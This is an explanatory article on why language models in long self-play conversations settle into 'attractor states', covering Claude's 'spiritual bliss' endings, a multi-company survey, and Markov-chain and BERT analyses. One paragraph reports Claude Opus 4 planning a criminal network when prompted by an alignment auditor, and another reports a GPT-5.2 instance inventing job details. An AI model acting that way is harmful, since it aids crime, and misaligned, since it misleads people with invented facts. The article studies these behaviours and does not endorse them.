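# Do preference-trained language models fall into attractor states over long conversations?

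## What are attractor states, and what is preference training?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually answer people, but a researcher can also connect two copies of one model so that they answer each other. After a while, these conversations often settle into a narrow theme, a fixed style or a loop. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a 2026 write-up from the AI safety research programme MATS, describes two instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that were told to talk about climbing. They began with questions about bouldering and skill levels, then discussed why one gym's V5 (a difficulty grade) is another gym's V3. Next they drafted a one-line reply for people caught in an argument about grades, and shortened it as they edited. By the end, they were sending the same words back and forth: "Grades are local." "Different gym, different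 scale."

Researchers call an ending like this an attractor state, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time. Its cause is less clear. Nearly all chatbots have gone through preference training, in which developers adjust a model using judgements of which response is better. Perhaps the resulting tendency towards warm, agreeable answers builds over thirty turns and produces endings such as Claude Opus 4's drift towards spiritual themes when it talks to itself. But these endings might equally come from other kinds of training, from feeding a model its own output, or from something common to all systems that predict text.

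### How a conversation becomes its own input

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of one; for Claude it averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model takes all the text so far and computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and starts again. The conversion is

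p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 those become about 78%, 20% and 2%; at T = 2, about 47%, 33% and 19%. A low temperature makes the favourite more of a favourite, and at zero the software takes the top token every time. (Even then, Anthropic warns, identical inputs can produce different outputs.)

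A model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during a conversation, so information carries over between turns only through the context window, the stretch of text the model can take as input. Each response "becomes part of a future input", according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. The window holds up to a million tokens in some of Anthropic's models. Formatting code called the chat template labels each message as coming from the system (standing instructions), the user or the assistant, and joins the messages into one sequence.

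Self-play is a conversation between two instances of the same model. The software that runs it, called the harness, typically passes each instance the other's messages under the user label. When a person takes part in a conversation, they add outside information every other turn. In self-play, the only new input after the opening prompt is the model's own output, which depends partly on random token sampling. A slight lean towards compliments in turn 3 therefore becomes part of the input for turns 4 and 5.

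The harness also determines what happens when the window fills up. It may drop the oldest turns. The Claude app instead has the model write a summary that replaces the history, as Anthropic's *parametric memory and context* explains.

### From base model to chatbot

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents but doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?"

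Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example responses. The model is still trained to predict the next token, and only the text is different. SFT doesn't compare one response with another.

Preference training adjusts a model using comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two or more responses to a prompt and mark the best one. Developers train a separate reward model to predict these choices by giving each response a score. The chatbot then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the weights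 directly from the compared pairs. With either method, an AI system can make the comparisons instead of people.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is not preference training, and neither is SFT. People often group RLVR with RLHF because the two can use the same algorithms. But RLVR's reward comes from a check rather than from anyone's preferences, such as whether the final number in a maths problem is right or whether the code passes its tests. If a loop already appears in a model after SFT alone, RLHF can't have caused it.

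In practice, developers combine these stages. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 template for early chatbots, used SFT on about 10,000 examples, followed by a reward model and RLHF. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs, and then RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1's training began with SFT on reasoning samples, followed by large-scale RLVR, more SFT, and a final stage that combined verifiable and preference rewards. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and distilling them into one. You can't tell from the finished chatbot alone which stage produced a given habit.

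Preference training is also hard to separate from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Much of Tülu 3's SFT data came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, chatbots that had already had preference training. A model that imitates them could pick up habits from that training without being trained on any comparisons itself.

RLHF normally scores one response to a prompt from a dataset, and the response doesn't determine the next prompt, though developers can build multi-turn versions. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the expense of judging long conversations also tends to make RLHF less effective in them. So if preference training shapes turn 30 of a self-play conversation, it probably does so as a side effect, through tendencies that were rewarded in single responses and then compound.

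### States, basins and cycles

In dynamical systems theory, a state is a complete description of a system at one moment, and a trajectory is the sequence of states the system passes through. If a ball rolls over hilly ground with some friction, the valley floor where it comes to rest is an attractor, and all the ground from which it would end up in that valley is the attractor's basin. A hollow halfway up the hillside is metastable, meaning that it may hold the ball for a long time, but a hard enough knock will send the ball further down. An attractor can also be a cycle, in which the system repeats the same few states forever.

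Strictly, the state of a conversation is all the text in the context window. Because that text grows every turn, the conversation never returns to an earlier state, even if the last forty messages are identical. Researchers therefore describe each turn more coarsely, by its topic, its style, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) uses this coarser kind of description, defining attractor-like behaviour as stable, topic-independent sets of behaviours that conversations settle into.

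Suppose conversations that open with soup recipes, tax law and football all drift into mutual thanks by turn 20. The mutual thanks are the attractor state, and the three openings lie in its basin, the mathematical term for the starting points that lead to it. (Ko and Geiping instead use "basin" for the region where conversations end up.) If the thanks go on for forty turns but then one instance brings up chess and the conversation moves on, the state was only metastable. A conversation can also cycle, as in one exchange in the MATS write-up between two copies of a version of the open model Olmo, where one instance kept saying it had no personal desires and the other kept thanking it for its understanding.

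A pattern counts as an attractor state only if trajectories enter it from varied starting points, stay in it, and return to it after a small disturbance.

Varied starting topics matter because a conversation that starts and ends on climbing may just have stayed on topic. Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial subjects and embedded every reply. When models debated copies of themselves, the conversations began in a shared region of the embedding space, then moved to a different region for each model. This separation persisted when the researchers replaced the "supporter" and "opposer" roles with neutral ones. When they repeated selected settings with three random seeds, the conversations reached similar regions. This is decent evidence that models enter attractor states, at least when discussing public controversies.

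Persistence is harder to establish because every run is finite. Twenty or thirty turns can't distinguish an attractor from a metastable state that would have lasted fifty. At ordinary sampling temperatures, nearly every token also keeps some small probability, so a long enough run might leave almost any loop. How often it would visit each state in the long run, its stationary distribution, is a separate question.

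Testing whether a model returns to a state requires disturbing it. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed GPT-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps and inserted foreign text partway through. When the loop kept a growing transcript, inserting about 40 tokens of text written to blend in was enough to make roughly half the runs finish in a different cluster of outputs from an undisturbed twin. But even without an insertion, random sampling made pairs of runs finish in different clusters about 35% of the time. Many disturbed runs also moved only briefly, so counting every run that moved overstates how many left for good.

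By these standards, the climbing loop is only a candidate attractor, because it appeared in one conversation and lasted a few turns, and nobody tried to disrupt it. GPT-5.2's broader tendency to design frameworks and procedures is a somewhat stronger candidate, because it appeared fairly consistently across five opening prompts. But those prompts were all near-paraphrases of "talk about whatever you like", so they cover few of the ways a conversation could start.

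### Narrow answers, repeated words and converging conversations

People discussing attractor states often cite evidence about two other things. One is diversity loss, a fall in the variety of responses a model gives, usually measured over repeated samples from one prompt. The other is verbatim repetition, the same string of words coming back within a single run. Convergence of a trajectory concerns where whole conversations go. Any of these can occur without the others, as three invented models show:

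| Invented model | 100 separate requests for a cat's name | Wording within a long conversation | Endings of 50 conversations with different openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | "Luna" 90 times | No sentence recurs | Fifty unrelated subjects |
| Birch | 60 different names | "Happy to help with that!" opens every reply | Fifty unrelated subjects |
| Cedar | 60 different names | No sentence recurs | Mutual thanks and farewells, freshly worded |

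Alder shows diversity loss, Birch repeats itself, and only Cedar has a plausible attractor state. A similar pattern to Cedar's appears in the MATS write-up, where two copies of Olmo wished each other calm harbours and guiding stars turn after turn, in slightly different words each time. A search for repeated strings could easily miss that. A finding that preference training reduces the variety of cat names doesn't show where a forty-turn conversation ends.

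### Candidate causes

Preference training could produce attractor states by making a few moods or formats so probable that long conversations drift towards them. If so, the states should be weaker or absent in the SFT version of a model compared with the version after RLHF or DPO, when both are tested under the same set-up.

Post-training that doesn't use preferences might also produce attractor states. SFT teaches a model to act as an assistant, but in self-play two assistants talk with no user to help. In one GPT-5.2 exchange, the instances asked each other for details of a job that neither had, until one made the details up. Ko and Geiping discuss a related argument that the assistant character is underspecified and, without a human partner, converges on whatever mode training reinforced most. That training could be SFT or RLVR as easily as RLHF.

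Self-conditioning, the effect of a model's past output on its next output, does not require post-training. Once a sentence has appeared three times in a transcript, a fourth appearance is a good prediction. Ko and Geiping cite earlier experiments in which repeatedly paraphrasing a text led to two-step cycles. The experimenters attributed these cycles to next-token prediction reinforcing itself. The MATS write-up suggests a related explanation, that strange conversations may push a model away from its fine-tuning and back into a "base model mode" of repeated patterns. If either explanation is right, base models should also get stuck in repeated patterns.

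The prompt and the harness can also change the outcome, even when the weights stay the same. In the MATS experiment, when the climbing prompt was repeated with a list of nine prohibitions (including no frameworks, no code and no talk of how AI systems think), three runs stayed on climbing and discussed technique in detail. Kaplanski found that memory rules matter too. After a 400-token insertion, about 36% of runs left their original cluster and finished outside it when the loop kept only its latest 12,000 characters, compared with about half when it kept the full history.

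These causes can also combine. Self-conditioning might explain why a closed loop settles, while training determines what it settles on, such as gratitude, policy documents or climbing grades. An experiment could then show that preference training changes what the loop settles on, but not whether a model without that training would still settle, but on something else.

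## What happens when two copies of a model talk freely?

The best-known attractor state comes from a test of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described it in May 2025 in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks. The company connected two instances of Claude, gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom" or "Feel free to pursue whatever you want", and analysed 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long.

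The conversations were very similar. In 90–100% of them, the instances quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other at length, in increasingly spiritual terms. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji, or messages made of blank space. In one example, the instances begin by politely proposing to compare their experiences as AI models. Midway through, one tells the other that its words bring "tears to metaphorical eyes". By the end, they are exchanging "Namaste" and stage directions such as "[Perfect stillness]".

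Anthropic also counted words and emoji. "Consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. "Eternal" averaged 54 uses and was missing from only one transcript, and "dance" averaged 60 and was missing from two. Emoji use varied more. The most widespread one, a dizzy star, appeared in about two-thirds of transcripts. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per transcript, but a single transcript contained 2,725, roughly nine-tenths of the total. The most extreme endings were therefore rarer than the spiritual vocabulary. Because the counts cover whole transcripts, they don't show when each phase began.

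The last phases also depended on the instances being unable to end the conversation. When Anthropic let them end it at any point, they typically did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but usually stopped before the conversation turned spiritual.

Claude Opus 4 also entered the bliss state in Anthropic's automated alignment tests, which give the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, instead of letting it talk freely. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and Claude began by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes and dead drops. It later admired the "profound beauty" of the system and finished with short lines of verse about a gateless gate.

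That 13% is better evidence for an attractor state than the 200 free conversations, because the starting points were so different. But the other 87% didn't get there in 50 turns, which limits the claim. Anthropic also didn't report interrupting conversations that had already reached bliss, so we don't know whether they would have returned to it.

### Later versions of Claude

Anthropic ran the free-conversation test again on several models for Claude Mythos Preview's April 2026 system card. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns, this time starting from variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Anthropic classified the conversations by their main topic and by how they ended.

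| Model | Most common topic | A frequent ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32% of conversations) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Swapping single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. The bliss ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. In half of its runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 mainly discussed the conversation itself.

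These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 90–100% from 2025, which included any conversation in which the instances explored consciousness or their own existence, even if it was mainly about something else.

The topic has also changed less than it seems. The uncertainty that Mythos Preview instances discuss is mostly about their own experience, and a typical opening is a question about what the other instance's experience is like right now, without "the rehearsed answer". The concern about performance in Opus 4.6 conversations is whether the two instances mean what they say. Claude models still talk about themselves when they have nothing else to do, but no longer rapturously.

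They also still have trouble stopping. In one Mythos Preview conversation, the instances discuss whether their uncertainty is genuine, write a sonnet together and begin saying goodbye. One promises that if another symbol comes, it will let that be the last word. The other thanks it and says that this is the last word, but the next message is a turtle emoji. Neither instance could have kept its promise, because the harness prompts for another message regardless.

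Emoji use can change a lot between neighbouring versions. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, while Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2. Opus 4.6 then ended more than half its conversations by swapping single emoji. The endings shouldn't vary this much under the same set-up if they came only from feeding a model its own output.

### GPT, Grok and mixed pairs

The MATS survey of February 2026, which produced the climbing conversation, tested models from several companies. Each model ran for 30 turns from each of five opening prompts, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". GPT-5.2 produced frameworks and procedures, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast tended towards ecstatic word salad. Another model spent 30–50% of its turns on farewells, which shrank from paragraphs to sentences, then words, and finally punctuation.

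Claude Opus 4.5 got less stuck than the other models. Its instances challenged each other's claims to honesty and agreed that the conversation had reached a natural end. They then sent several blank messages, until one pointed out that exchanging silence was the same loop and the other agreed that even the silence had become "a bit".

A conversation can also lock into one register when the two models have different training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a covenant to honour it and performed a ritual. Sonnet then warned that they were "iterating on our own outputs". Grok agreed in the same mystical language, and the two ended up sending each other "Synchroil rests." In *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?*, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 start with the nature of consciousness and escalate to "cosmic comedy" and melting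 snowflakes. We can't tell from a mixed pair which model is causing the shift.

The MATS experimenters also asked one instance to play a human user, which should have made the conversation more ordinary. With Grok, the "user" began by asking for help with Excel pivot tables, but several turns later both instances were writing in capitals about fantasy football, video-game bosses and a synthwave playlist. When Claude played both parts, the "user" said goodbye, sent hearts, said goodbye again and eventually narrated the laptop closing. The new role changed the subject matter more than it changed the escalation or the lingering farewells. The "user" was still a language model, so no outside information entered the conversation.

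The nine prohibitions against the pattern accompanied steadier GPT-5.2 conversations about climbing, but in a conversation with no set topic they only delayed the procedures. That conversation started with why people can be busy but unsatisfied. By turn 22, one instance was asking the other to choose from two lists of keywords so that it could prescribe a ten-minute exercise. The final message was a procedure for writing a paragraph, including banned words.

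I would not put much weight on the details of this survey. It has only five conversations per model, and the descriptions of what each model "does" come from reading transcripts. The prompts were also suggestive. "Explore freely" and "Go wherever feels right" sound like meditation instructions, and all five prompts leave a model with little to talk about except its situation. One reader of the published transcripts noticed that the Opus 4.5 instances seemed to know immediately that they were two AIs. The stated system prompt wouldn't have told them this, so they may have had a different one.

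The themes vary from model to model, but long goodbyes and shrinking messages recur in both the survey and Anthropic's tests. All these set-ups require a reply every turn, and none gives the models a reason to change the subject.

### Small biases that add up

The most popular explanation of the bliss state comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025). He argues that Claude has a slight tendency to talk about consciousness and spirituality, which you wouldn't notice if you asked it about flatworm genetics. When Claude replies to Claude, each message builds on the last, until the conversation is about nothing else.

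A toy model shows what this requires. Let w be the spiritual intensity of a message, and suppose the reply has intensity

a·w + b

where a is the share of the intensity that carries over and b is the small amount the model adds by itself. If b is 1 and a is 0.5, a conversation starting from zero levels off at 2, because the limit is b/(1 − a). If a is 0.95, it levels off at 20. If a is 1, it climbs by one every turn and never levels off. The same slight push can therefore be invisible or overwhelming, depending on how closely each reply matches the tone of the message before it. A person who keeps asking about flatworms would stop the build-up.

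Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, thinks this explanation is about right. In *Claude Finds God* (2025), an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Bowman suggested that models learn during fine-tuning to take conversations in a warm, curious, open-hearted direction, and that building on this fifty times produces mantras. Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, found the explanation less satisfying. Claude has many slight tendencies, and Fish was surprised that this one dominated so consistently, though perhaps it is just slightly stronger than the rest.

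Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, raised a better objection. If each instance exaggerates what the other has just said, the conversation should become more and more manic, but Claude's conversations calm down and end in silence or a lone candle emoji. The toy model can't produce this decline, because intensity that starts at zero only ever rises or levels off. Fish agreed that the phase changes were puzzling. A loop that reinforced talk of consciousness should have kept deepening it, yet Claude moved on to gratitude, then bliss, then near-emptiness.

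The idea could still hold if something other than intensity accumulates. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post, suggests several candidates, including simplicity and agreement. If every turn leaves the instances with less to disagree about, they will have less to say, and "everything is one" is hard to contradict. This version predicts the silence and also fits the later models that end by swapping emoji, whatever the topic. It fits Mythos Preview less well, since more than half of that model's conversations stay coherent and keep returning to the same points.

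Another of Anthropic's tests suggests that the rise and fall don't require two Claudes to encourage each other. In this test, described in the Mythos Preview card, the user side of the conversation consisted of "hi", over and over. Mythos Preview was confused for about seven turns. Then it settled on a way to fill the time, often a serial story with a growing cast of animals, and escalated it over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi". The incoming messages never became warmer or more dramatic, so the model must have been building on its own earlier replies.

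The bias explanation can account for the change of theme between versions, because new training produces a new bias, which the loop then amplifies. But if we work out the bias from the ending, the explanation fits any ending at all. Alexander's own analogy has the same problem. People who asked ChatGPT to reproduce an image again and again ended up with grotesque caricatures of Black people, and Alexander inferred a slight bias towards adding diversity. Some readers replied that the image generator simply makes everything a little darker and browner each time, and one of them started with a tree and got an almost black picture. Both sides could be right that a small bias had built up, but the final image didn't show which bias it was. To test the explanation on Claude, researchers would need to measure a model's leanings in single replies first and then predict where its long conversations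 will end.

### Does Claude like it there?

The same forum post considers whether models enter the bliss state because they prefer it. Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 some of the transcripts, and the model described the states as positive and joyous and concluded that the interactions should continue. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* argues that this isn't persuasive, because calling a state joyous is different from steering a conversation towards it. It also asks why Claude, if it were pursuing its preferences, wouldn't spend the time on something it chooses in preference tests, such as designing a cheap water filter for disaster areas.

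The seven-turn exits are even harder to reconcile with a preference for bliss, because when Claude could leave, it usually did so before reaching that state. Fish suggested that the models might not want to go that far, and that a conversation with no exit forces them to. Leaving early could also be a habit of ending conversations politely once the thanks have started. Under either explanation, the exits give little reason to think that Claude seeks out bliss.

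### An assistant with nobody to assist

A different explanation starts from the assistant character. In *the void* (2025), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that developers invented the AI assistant without properly defining who it was. A base model has no such character but is trained to play one in post-training, and it has to fill in the missing personality from human writing, including writing about chatbots.

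This might lead to a conversation about consciousness, because two badly defined characters with no user to set them a task could naturally start by discussing what they are. This accounts for the opening better than the bias explanation does. It also fits the change of theme fairly well, since all three models' conversations were about the models themselves. Opus 4's were about consciousness, Opus 4.6's about performance and Mythos Preview's about uncertainty.

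An undefined character explains GPT-5.2's behavior less well, since that model also has no user to respond to but writes procedures. A reader who ran the MATS set-up on GPT-4o got increasingly elaborate plans for "stakeholder engagement" in schools. An undefined character might explain why models fall back on something, but not why one falls back on mysticism and another on project management. It also doesn't explain why bliss was so pronounced in Claude, whose developer has put unusual effort into defining its character.

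### Prompts and character training

The prompts could partly explain the bliss state, since telling a chatbot that it has complete freedom and no task more or less invites it to reflect on itself. But Bowman and Fish both expected prompts to matter more than they did. Bowman had been trying to reproduce a different kind of conversation, familiar from online experiments, in which Claude instances produce apocalyptic prophecies in the style of a computer terminal. Even with prompts written to encourage that, Bowman got almost none of it, and the bliss state kept appearing instead. Claude could also start on an ordinary subject, reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion and then move into the bliss state.

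The later tests in the Mythos Preview card give a cleaner comparison because Anthropic used the same family of prompts for every model. The conversations still developed differently from model to model. Prompts can help explain why so many models talk about themselves, but only a difference between the models can explain why Opus 4.1 sometimes reached bliss and Opus 4.5 never did.

Alexander suggests that character training causes the bliss state. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and in human writing a person with all those traits is "kind of a hippie". On this account, Claude's interest in consciousness is a side effect of that training, which would be consistent with Anthropic's statement that the bliss state emerged without intentional training for it. It would also explain why the theme changes from version to version, if the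 character training changed too.

According to one commenter on *the void*, Anthropic writes a detailed description of the character and has an AI judge responses for consistency with it. If Alexander is right, this preference training supplied at least the theme of the bliss state.

Successive versions of Claude differ in much more than their character training. Bowman pointed out that the models that showed the bliss state to varying degrees also differed in their pretraining, in the text used for it, and in the kinds and proportions of fine-tuning, which made them "so far from being controlled experiments". The same problem affects the comparison between Opus 4.1 and the 4.5 generation. Anthropic changed something that removed the bliss ending, but the self-interaction results don't show whether it was the preference training.

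## What does Markov-chain theory say about where a long exchange ends?

Claude's conversations ended differently from version to version, but some results from the theory of Markov chains hold for nearly any language model, whatever its training. Markov chains are systems that move randomly between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. For ordinary sampling, the theory implies that no loop lasts forever and that the opening prompt eventually stops mattering, though that may take much longer than any conversation.

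### A conversation with two states

Suppose a conversation is always either roaming between subjects or looping. On each turn, a roaming conversation has a 5% chance of starting to loop, and a looping conversation has a 0.5% chance of breaking out. The full set of probabilities is the chain's transition matrix:

| | Roaming next turn | Looping next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Roaming now | 0.95 | 0.05 |
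| Looping now | 0.005 | 0.995 |

In the long run, the conversation must enter the loop as often as it leaves. If π is the share of turns it spends looping, then

0.05 × (1 − π) = 0.005 × π

which gives π = 0.05/0.055, or about 91%. This split, 91% looping and 9% roaming, is the stationary distribution. If 91% of a large batch of conversations are looping on one turn, about 91% will be looping on the next, though not all the same ones. Each visit to the loop lasts 1/0.005 = 200 turns on average.

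A conversation that starts out roaming approaches that 91% gradually. Each turn multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.945, which is the matrix's second eigenvalue (the largest is always 1). The chance of looping after n turns is therefore 0.91 × (1 − 0.945^n), or 39% after 10 turns, 74% after 30 and 91% after 100. Bigger chains have more eigenvalues, and these still control the approach to the stationary distribution, as *Masked diffusion as random sequential adsorption* (2026) notes. A chain's mixing time is the number of steps it needs to get within a chosen distance of its stationary distribution, wherever it started. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) gives this time as proportional to 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the second eigenvalue. Here, 1/(1 − λ) is about 18 turns.

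Changing the two probabilities shows how little a 30-turn test reveals about the long run:

| Chance of entering the loop | Chance of leaving it | Long-run share looping | Share looping at turn 30 | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 91% | 74% | 200 turns |
| 0.5% | 0.05% | 91% | 14% | 2,000 turns |
| 5% | 0.05% | 99% | 78% | 2,000 turns |

If entering and leaving a loop both become ten times rarer, the long-run share of conversations in a loop stays at 91%, but the share looping at turn 30 falls from 74% to 14%. If only exits become ten times rarer, the share at turn 30 barely changes, even though the average loop then lasts 2,000 turns. So if preference training made loops ten times harder to leave, a comparison of endings at turn 30 would probably miss it. Researchers would have to measure exits directly, but at an exit rate of 0.5% per turn, 86% of looping conversations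 would go another 30 turns without one.

This simple version assumes a loop is as easy to leave on its fiftieth turn as on its second. That's doubtful, because every repetition adds to the text the model is responding to. A more accurate version needs to include that text in its state.

### The whole window as the state

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats the entire contents of the context window as the state. If the vocabulary has T tokens and the window holds K of them, there are roughly T^K possible states. At each step the model adds a token and, once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. Only T states can follow any given state, one for each token the model could add, because the rest of the new window is carried over from the old one.

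The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities never gives a token zero probability, so from any full window the model has some chance, however tiny, of writing any other full window over the next K steps. The standard conditions for chains of this kind, given in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), are that every context can be reached from every other and that the chain does not cycle with a fixed period. Under these conditions, the chain has exactly one stationary distribution, and a long enough run visits each context as often as that distribution predicts, whatever the opening prompt.

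This rules out permanent attractors. A permanent attractor would be a closed set, a group of states that the chain can enter but never leave. Two separate closed sets would each have their own stationary distribution, but the chain has only one. So a model that meets the conditions can't have one permanent attractor for gratitude and another for project management. Its attractor states can only be metastable, meaning that a conversation that reached one would eventually leave and later return.

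The result holds for base models, models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and models after preference training. Training can change how often a conversation enters a state and how long it stays there, but it can't make the state permanent as long as every token keeps a nonzero probability.

### When a loop can last for ever

Greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, breaks that condition. Each window then has only one possible successor, and the number of windows is finite, so unless the model stops, it must eventually return to a window it has already had, as *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves. From there it repeats the same cycle of text forever, and different openings can lead to different cycles.

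The same paper uses this to explain repetitive greedy text. But the proof doesn't show how soon the cycle starts or how long it is. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are 10^5000 possible windows. If the model's choices were effectively arbitrary, the first repeat would typically come after roughly 10^2500 tokens. The finite window alone therefore can't explain a loop that appears within a page, which must come from what the model has learned about text.

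Truncated sampling is a less obvious exception. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up, say, 90% of the probability and discards the rest. Suppose that after enough farewells, every token that could start something else falls into the discarded 10%. The conversation is then in a closed set, which it can't leave. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) proved a related result by constructing a model that always stops under ordinary sampling but may run forever under truncated decoding. How often truncation traps a chat model is unknown, but sampling settings can determine whether a loop is permanent or just very long.

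The argument no longer applies if the text stored outside the window can grow without limit, because there is then no finite list of states. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) considers such a procedure, which adds each new token to the end of a sequence that can be longer than the model's window. The argument also wouldn't apply to a model that could write an unlimited number of notes to itself.

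### Why the long run is a poor guide to turn 30

Zekri and colleagues also worked out how fast the chain must converge. After n steps, with n at least K, no transition probability differs from its limit by more than

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ε is the smallest chance of getting from one full window to another in K steps. They tried this out on a tiny model with two tokens and a three-token window, which has 14 states in all. At temperature 2 it reached its stationary distribution in about 30 steps, and at temperature 1 in about 300. At temperature 0.2 it still hadn't got there after a million steps.

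The formula is nearly useless for a real model. The probabilities of all T^K full windows must add up to one, so the smallest can't be more than 1/T^K. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, ε is at most 10^−5000, and the formula guarantees almost nothing until around 10^5000 steps. When Zekri and colleagues plotted it for larger models, they set ε to one in a million, far more than any such model could have. But this doesn't show that real models converge slowly. If a model picked every token uniformly at random, its output after 1,000 tokens would not depend at all on the earlier text, and the formula would still give around 10^5000 steps.

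A more basic problem is that a typical self-play test ends before the chain reaches any of the states that the stationary distribution describes. In this analysis, windows that aren't yet full are transient, meaning the chain passes through them once and never returns, so the stationary distribution gives them no weight. Thirty messages of 300 tokens each come to only 9,000 tokens, far too few to fill a million-token window. The opening prompt stays in the window throughout and can affect every reply.

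So the theorem rules out almost nothing about a conversation's state at turn 30. It does imply that a conversation can stay in a loop for hundreds of turns without having reached its final state.

### What holds a metastable state together

In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) studied metastable states in BERT and similar masked language models, which fill in a hidden word using the words on both sides of it. BERT isn't a chatbot and had no preference training. In each run, the researchers hid a randomly chosen token in a short passage, let the model sample a replacement, and repeated this up to 10,000 times. Every token had some probability of being sampled, so the chain had a single stationary distribution.

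They proved that such a chain can still take extremely long to leave a region. Suppose that leaving always means replacing a token with one that the model scores at least Δ lower. Then the chance of leaving on any one step is at most

V × exp(−Δ/τ)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and τ is the temperature. With 30,000 tokens and a margin of 20, this is about 1 in 16,000 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it is about 1 in 8 trillion. A moderate change in the scores or the temperature can therefore turn a brief pause into a state that looks permanent.

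The traps they found in practice were shallower. Across 30 runs at temperature 1, there were 17, which lasted 671 steps on average. The longest, a row of full stops, lasted 4,950 steps. Only four of the 17 met the theorem's condition, and even for those the formula gives no useful minimum duration. For the row of full stops, it guarantees only 0.014 steps.

Most of the traps lasted because their words made one another likely, even where an individual word wasn't the model's top choice. In a sentence about winners being awarded two points while losers would be awarded one, BERT gave other words a higher probability than "while" and "would", but the rest of the sentence was stable enough to last. One run spent more than 3,000 steps on variations of a sentence about population density per square mile. The wording of the Olmo conversation about calm harbours varied in a similar way.

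The runs also show that a chain can visit a subject without ending there. Sana and colleagues started 50 runs from five subjects, such as food and sport, and had a classifier score the text every 200 steps. The politics score rose above its baseline at least once in 46 runs, but most runs ended elsewhere. Scores for the original subjects also fell. In runs that began with food, for example, the average food score dropped from 0.83 to 0.04.

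Metastable states can therefore arise without preference training or a conversation. It's enough for each part of a text to make the other parts likely. But BERT rewrites a short passage in place, whereas a chatbot keeps adding replies to a growing transcript, so these states could be harder or easier to leave in chat.

### Paraphrasing in circles

Researchers can avoid a growing transcript by giving a model only its latest text and the same instruction at each step, so that the text is the Markov chain's state.

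Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then paraphrase the paraphrases, for 15 rounds. The texts soon began to alternate, each version closely resembling the one from two rounds before. On a scale where 1 means identical, this similarity was 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B. The similarity between a text and its direct paraphrase was about 0.32.

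The task partly explains why the cycle has two steps. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and the instruction rules out returning B unchanged. When the researchers also supplied the previous version and required a text that differed from both, the cycle grew to three steps. Repeated polishing and back-and-forth translation also produced two-step cycles.

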